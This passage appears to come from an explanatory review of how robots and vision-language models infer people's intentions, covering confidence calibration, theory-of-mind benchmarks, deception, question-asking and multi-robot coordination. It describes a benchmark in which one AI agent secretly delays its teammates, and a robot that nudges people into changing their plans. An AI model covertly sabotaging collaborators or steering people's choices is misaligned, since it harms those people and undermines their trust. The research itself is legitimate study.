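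The robot can correct its overconfidence by treating "90%" as 70% and "60%" as 50%. This works because its guesses are still more accurate when its confidence is higher. A robot that states 60% every morning and is right 60% of the time has zero calibration error, but its confidence gives no hint of which mornings call for caution. AUROC measures this difference as the chance that a randomly chosen right guess has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The robot that always states 60% scores 50%, no better than chance, while the overconfident robot scores 60% and is therefore the more useful of the two once its confidence is corrected.

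*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found much the same in language-model agents that had to decide when to ask for clarification. Confidence consistently exceeded the success rate with all three methods tested. The scores could still rank decisions from safer to riskier, but they need recalibrating before they can be read as probabilities.

### Confidence when the camera sees badly

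Recalibration assumes that conditions stay the same. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five VLMs under changing conditions. The models, none with more than 10 billion parameters, answered questions about driving scenes, first with clear images and then with glare, fog, motion blur or blurred lens patches added. The table shows how glare affected answers to 1,117 questions about details such as the number and position of objects around a car. Each cell gives the percentage with clear images, then with glare. The researchers calculated AUROC from a separate uncertainty score that accounts for how much the answer depended on the image.

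| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 67.0 → 60.0 | 49.5 → 63.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 63.5 → 55.1 | 54.7 → 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 64.7 → 52.1 | 29.5 → 40.4 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 61.6 → 54.9 | 23.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 51.7 → 55.2 | 19.1 → 21.9 |

Glare did not always change accuracy and the reliability of confidence in the same direction. It made DriveFusionQA slightly more accurate and slightly better calibrated, but worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Alpamayo became less accurate but better at distinguishing them. The Qwen result is the most worrying for a robot. Qwen lost almost a third of its correct answers under glare, yet its average confidence barely changed if it was overconfident at every level. In that case, its average confidence equals its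 accuracy plus its calibration error, which is about 92% with clear images and 93% with glare.

On another set of questions, from French driving theory tests, none of the four kinds of damage changed any model's accuracy by much more than two points. Motion blur still lowered Gemma's AUROC from 55.1% to 49.6%, which is chance, so checking accuracy alone would have missed this harm. DriveFusionQA had the lowest calibration error on this set and an AUROC near chance throughout, much like the robot that always states 60%.

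Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that highlights the parts of an image a model attends to. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the theory questions by about seven points, but higher accuracy did not always come with more reliable confidence across the models. None of the question sets was specifically about intentions.

### Confidence about other people

There is less evidence on confidence in judgments about people, and much of it comes from text. *Jev-ToM* (2026) tested a model called Jev on nine sets of theory-of-mind questions with supplied answers. Its confidence errors differed between sets, so a cut-off such as "act above 90%" that works for one kind of question may fail for another.

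In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models had to infer authors' ages from their writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high confidence score mainly reflected which model had produced it.

*CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 language models with people. On questions designed to test calibration, the models were right 65.9% of the time with an average confidence of 85.9%, while people were right 72.2% of the time with an average confidence of 79.3%. The models' confidence was also a weaker guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 57.3%, compared with 71.4% for people. But these questions were separate from the study's stories about false beliefs, so the figures may not apply to judgments about minds.

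In *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a small specialised model, not a VLM, that predicts from behaviour whether a pedestrian will cross. Letting it skip the fifth of cases that looked least like its training data raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, so many of its errors were evidently on cases that resembled that data.

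It would help a robot to know whether its doubt comes from what it saw or from what it inferred. If it isn't sure which cupboard the woman opened, it should look again. If it saw the cupboard clearly but she could still want any of several drinks, it should ask, because looking again won't help. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains VLMs to state separate confidences for what they saw and for their reasoning. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B's visual confidence hardly changed in 64–73% of cases when parts of what it had written about the image and its reasoning were varied. After the calibration training, the share was 70–79%. A model can thus learn to state confidences that are right on average, even though its confidence about a particular scene depends little on how the model interpreted it.

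Comparing several of a model's answers may indicate its reliability better than asking it to state its confidence as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* combined the confidence scores that robot-controlling VLMs gave for several wordings of the same instruction, which consistently reduced calibration error. This method can't remove an error that the model makes under every wording.

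### What agents say and what they do

Even a well-calibrated observer has to decide how much to trust what a partner says about its plans. SoMi-ToM (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests this, among other things. Three AI agents, Jack, Jane and John, play the building game Minecraft and have to make something together, such as two boats. They talk, divide the work, collect wood and craft tools. All three cooperate in 20 of the 35 tasks, but in the other 15 Jane secretly tries to delay the others.

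The benchmark has 1,225 questions with three options each. For 1,050 of them, the model takes the role of one agent and identifies which materials or tools it or another agent has. It receives a few screenshots and a written record of the conversation and the results of its own actions. For the other 175, which come after the task, the model receives a subtitled video and identifies what the group was making or who did what. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the figures for possessions are from runs with step-by-step reasoning.

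| Question | People | Average of models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do I have? | 91.9 | 54.6 | 70.3 |
| What does another agent have? | 89.0 | 47.6 | 55.1 |
| What is the group's final goal? | 100.0 | 84.3 | 100.0 |
| Who made the first item? | 95.2 | 62.4 | 88.6 |
| What did this agent do? | 90.5 | 62.6 | 81.0 |

As in IntentBench and EgoToM, models did best at inferring goals. They were much worse at tracking what had happened along the way, partly because they assumed that announced actions had been carried out. In Fan and colleagues' example, an agent says it will collect three logs and later reports that it has two. Models often still assumed it had three, although the prompt included a warning that a command to collect something doesn't guarantee success. Similarly, when John said he was about to place a chest, a model concluded that he had placed it. The researchers found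 these errors by reading the models' reasoning and don't say how common they were.

The agents in these examples meant what they said, but then things turned out differently. A robot can handle this if it treats statements as evidence and keeps updating. Suppose the woman says she'll have coffee, which raises its probability to 96%, with 4% for tea. She then opens the coffee cupboard and closes it without taking anything. With the likelihoods used earlier for that action, 0.05 for coffee and 0.9 for tea, the probability of coffee falls to 57%. The action should offset most of the evidence from her statement, since she may have found the tin empty.

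SoMi-ToM is weaker evidence about deliberate obstruction. The goal question is what "the people in the video" are making, so a model can get full marks without detecting that Jane is working against the others. The main results also combine the tasks with and without obstruction.

### When a partner gains by misleading

Suppose only one portion of coffee is left, and the woman has asked the robot to save it for her. Her flatmate wants it too and knows the robot is watching. He could walk to the tea cupboard on the right and come back for the coffee once the robot has turned away.

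For someone sincere, walking right has a likelihood of 0.1 if he wants coffee and 0.7 if he wants tea. Let m be the chance that, if he wants coffee, he will act as though he wanted tea. The likelihood of walking right when he wants coffee is then

(1 − m) × 0.1 + m × 0.7

The table shows the probability the robot should assign to coffee if both drinks were equally likely at first. The last column assumes that he then opens the tea cupboard, with the same likelihoods, and that someone who sets out to mislead continues to do so.

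| Chance that he would mislead (m) | After he walks right | After he also opens the tea cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 36% | 34% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

A robot that assumes sincerity uses the top row. The more he pretends, the more certain it becomes, and it may leave the coffee unguarded. If the robot allows for pretence, it learns very little from the second action, because a pretender would have done the same. Watching for longer is therefore a poor defence, and so is a good calibration record earned with people who had no reason to mislead the robot. IntentVLM assumes that nobody deceives, which amounts to setting m to zero.

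Some actions are better evidence of an intention because a pretender would lose something by taking them. Someone who makes a pot of tea and drinks it probably wanted tea.

A robot can also try to watch its partner when the partner doesn't know it is there. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots with forward-facing cameras. The hider followed one of several routes, and the seeker had to work out which. Whenever the hider saw the seeker, it evaded it and then resumed its route. A seeker that just closed in kept triggering these evasions, and its estimate of the route became inaccurate. The researchers' seeker instead drove the hider towards a spot where the possible routes diverged, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider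 went.

In a real room, with one of the researchers steering the hider, this seeker needed 27 time steps to catch it. The seeker that closed in on the hider needed 24 more steps than this, and one that searched at random needed 39 more. The hider was evading, which is simpler than planting false clues, and the seeker knew all the possible routes in advance. The seeker also used an object detector and learned models of the routes rather than a VLM.

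MOSAIC's competitive trials provide little evidence of how easily a skilled deceiver would fool a VLM observer, because few of the models signalled clearly enough to mislead anyone.

### Asking

With a cooperative partner, the quickest way to settle a doubt is usually to ask. The difficulty is to ask seldom enough. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a cooking robot that weighs its uncertainty against the cost of interrupting. The person first states a preference, such as "something sweet and healthy", and then the two take turns to act. A language model keeps a list of n dishes the person might be making, each with a probability. The robot asks a question when

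H > C(t) × log n

H is the entropy of the probabilities, and C(t) is the penalty for interrupting. The penalty is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot doesn't ask twice in a row. Dividing both sides by log n gives the uncertainty as a share of its maximum. With the probabilities from the inverse planning example, that share is 0.72 just after the woman takes a mug and 0.33 after she walks to the left cupboard. With C at 0.5, the robot would ask after she takes the mug but not after she walks to the cupboard.

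The robot estimates how each possible answer to a question would change the probabilities, then picks the question that should reduce the entropy most. For example, "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the candidates are oatmeal and a parfait.

The researchers ran 967 simulated meals, averaging 22.7 steps. Without questions, the robot made 4.90 mistakes per meal and its top guess was right 57.5% of the time. With questions, it made 4.10 mistakes using a small language model and 3.12 using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its top guess was right 75.2% and 78.9% of the time. It asked 1.94 questions per meal. (The paper also puts the last wrong guess within the first 7% of the meal, which is hard to square with a top guess that is wrong more than a fifth of the time.)

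Asking questions helps only if the robot can work out what the answers imply. When it had a list of all 30 recipes but no examples of how people make them, asking questions raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 64.0%. With many examples of each recipe, asking questions raised its accuracy from 68.4% to 95.0%, and the mistakes disappeared.

A weakness of the rule is that it accounts for how uncertain the robot is but not for how serious a mistake would be. When equally uncertain, the robot would ask which spoon to use as readily as whether to use the last of the milk.

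All these results come from text descriptions and simulated people who made no mistakes. In three trials with a real robot, the participants spoke their actions aloud so the robot didn't have to recognise them, and each step took 12–14 seconds to compute. Asking the flatmate whether he wants the coffee wouldn't reliably reveal his intention, because if he is willing to fake a walk to the tea cupboard, he could also lie.

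### Letting the next move reveal the goal

A robot can often get the same information without speaking. Some moments in a task are more revealing than others, because people with different goals would do different things next. Ghose and colleagues call these critical decision points in their 2026 study. To find them, they compare the actions that the robot expects under each pair of goals and add up the differences:

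M = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ), over all pairs of goals i and j

Here πᵢ gives the probability of each next action for someone with goal i, and D measures how much two such distributions differ. When the woman is about to take a mug, the probability of each next action is the same whether she wants coffee or tea, so D is zero for that pair of goals. Once she has the mug, she goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.1 if she wants coffee, and these probabilities are swapped if she wants tea. If D is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), it is now 0.6. A robot that hands her the mug helps her whichever drink she wants, and she sooner reaches the point where her next action gives evidence of which one it is.

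The study's cooking robot works on this principle. It prefers actions that suit many recipes, such as fetching a spoon, which leaves the person to make the choices that reveal which recipe they are making. In simulation, with 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, the robot added 0.70 unnecessary steps per meal. A robot that sought the most information at each step added 7.02, and one that acted on its current best guess added 11.0. A version that ignored what had already happened added 9.46, because it fetched combinations of items that no recipe uses.

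The robot had to wait before relying on its guesses, though, because the last wrong one typically came about halfway through the meal. It was also given every recipe in advance, and the simulated people never changed their minds. The test with a real robot covered only two meals, and one of the researchers played the partner.

### Movements that are easy to read

The woman is also watching the robot to infer its intentions, and two robots that can't communicate have to infer each other's. If each agent makes its own plans obvious, the other has less to work out.

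Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo (2025), in *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems*, studied robot teams that had to meet at one place or split up among several without exchanging messages. Each robot keeps a probability for every valid assignment of robots to tasks and updates it by observing where the other robots are heading. Before it moves, it predicts how the movement would look to the others, given their sensors. A drone that can measure only angles, for example, can't tell how far away another robot is. The robots choose movements that advance the task and reduce the team's uncertainty, so they take exaggerated paths towards their targets.

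For example, suppose two cupboards are three metres ahead of a robot, one a metre to its left and the other a metre to its right. The direct path to the left cupboard is 3.16 metres long, but after the first metre forward the robot has moved only 33 centimetres to the left. If it instead moves a full metre to the left during that first metre forward and then goes straight ahead, its destination is clear much sooner, but the path is 3.41 metres long, or 8% longer.

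In simulations with two to five robots, Bramblett and colleagues found that teams whose members reasoned about each other's viewpoints succeeded more often than teams whose members considered only their own. The advantage increased with team size and was small for pairs with many tasks but substantial for teams of four or more. The robots knew where every task was and what sensors the others carried, but a household robot couldn't assume it knew as much about a stranger.

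People can read a robot's movements too, and may change their plans in response. In *Visual Proactivity*, Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026) had 30 participants carry an object to one of four places where a robot would take it from them. The robot predicted which place the person was heading for. If another place was closer to the robot, the robot steered between the two as a hint. In 54% of the trials that ended at the two places nearer the robot, the person had started towards a different place and switched without a word. In 30%, the robot gave way and went where the person was going, and in 16% it slowed down and asked.

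Trials with hints took 8.3 seconds longer on average, though participants did not rate the robot's speed as less appropriate. Some misunderstood at first, and one thought the robot was heading for the wrong place before realising that it was guiding them. The hints also changed what people wanted rather than helping the robot find it out. That hardly matters for a handover point, but if a woman who came for tea accepts coffee because the machine is already running, the robot has not inferred her intention correctly.

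### Exchanging messages

Machines can avoid much of this guesswork by announcing what they are doing. In *D-VLC*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated team of two drones and a wheeled robot with an arm, each controlled by its own VLM, in buildings they had no map of. The robots sent one another short updates on what they had found, where they were and where they would go next. If a robot was about to choose a target that a teammate had already chosen, it picked another. When a drone found a closed door, it sent the door's location and asked the robot with the arm to open it.

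The team completed 76.7–90.0% of its 30 trials, depending on which of five VLMs it used, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4-Mini. A version that chose where to explore by geometry alone completed 66.7%. This comparison shows the benefit of the VLMs' choices, not of the messages, because the geometric version exchanged the same messages. Messages do not always help. In the household study by Szlatincsán and colleagues, shared knowledge saved the stronger models work but slowed the weakest one.

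Messages also go out of date. The robots in D-VLC act without waiting for one another, so their maps can temporarily disagree, and two robots could choose the same room before either hears from the other. Cars have less margin for delay. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in half a second, so a position that arrives half a second late is wrong by more than the length of most cars. An announced manoeuvre, such as "I will let you go first", stays valid for longer, but only if the driver keeps to it, so the receiver again faces the problem of the three logs.

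Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications on vehicles that share what they see and what they intend to do. Sharing helps cars detect what is hidden from their own sensors. But most of the evidence comes from simulations, curated benchmarks and recorded data. Coordination through language models and VLMs also still lacks safety guarantees that anyone can verify in real time. And some road users send nothing, so a car must still infer their intentions from what it sees.

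### Acting, waiting or asking in the kitchen

The woman has just taken a mug, and the robot estimates a 54% chance that she wants coffee, 43% tea and 3% water. Suppose making the right drink now would save her 60 seconds, while making the wrong one would delay her by 120 seconds because it would fill her only clean mug.

Making coffee immediately would delay her by about 23 seconds on average (0.54 × 60 − 0.46 × 120 ≈ −23), so the robot shouldn't do it.

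If the robot waits for her next move, there is a 42% chance that she goes left, which raises the probability of coffee to 89%, and a 36% chance that she goes right, which raises the probability of tea to 84%. Otherwise it learns little and leaves her alone. The delay reduces the value of the right drink to, say, 48 seconds. Acting is then worth 30 seconds if she goes left and 21 if she goes right, so waiting is worth 0.42 × 30 + 0.36 × 21, or about 20 seconds.

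If it asks, it gets the drink right, but she has to stop and answer. She might lose 18 seconds if she has nothing else to do, or 48 if she is on the phone.

| What the robot does | Time saved if she is free | Time saved if she is on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Makes coffee at once | −23 seconds | −23 seconds |
| Waits for her next move | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Asks her | 42 seconds | 12 seconds |

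If she is free, it should therefore ask her. If she is on the phone, it should wait, and meanwhile it can set out a spoon, which she will need for either coffee or tea.

The option of asking also changes how sure the robot must be before it acts. Filling the mug has a break-even accuracy of 67%, but that figure compares acting with doing nothing. Let c be the cost of a question as a share of what correct help is worth, and ℓ the value of a wrong guess on the same scale. Acting beats asking only when the accuracy a satisfies

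a > 1 − c / (1 + |ℓ|)

With c at 0.3 and ℓ at −2, the robot needs to be 90% sure of her intention before it fills the mug. If that would use the last of the milk, ℓ is −9 and it needs to be 97% sure. If she is on the phone and ℓ is still −2, c is 0.8 and 73% is enough.

These thresholds work well only if the robot's confidence is well calibrated. The overconfident robot from the 100 mornings would reach 90% confidence, skip the question and fill the mug. Since it is right only 70% of the time at that level, it would save her an average of 6 seconds, whereas asking would have saved her 42.
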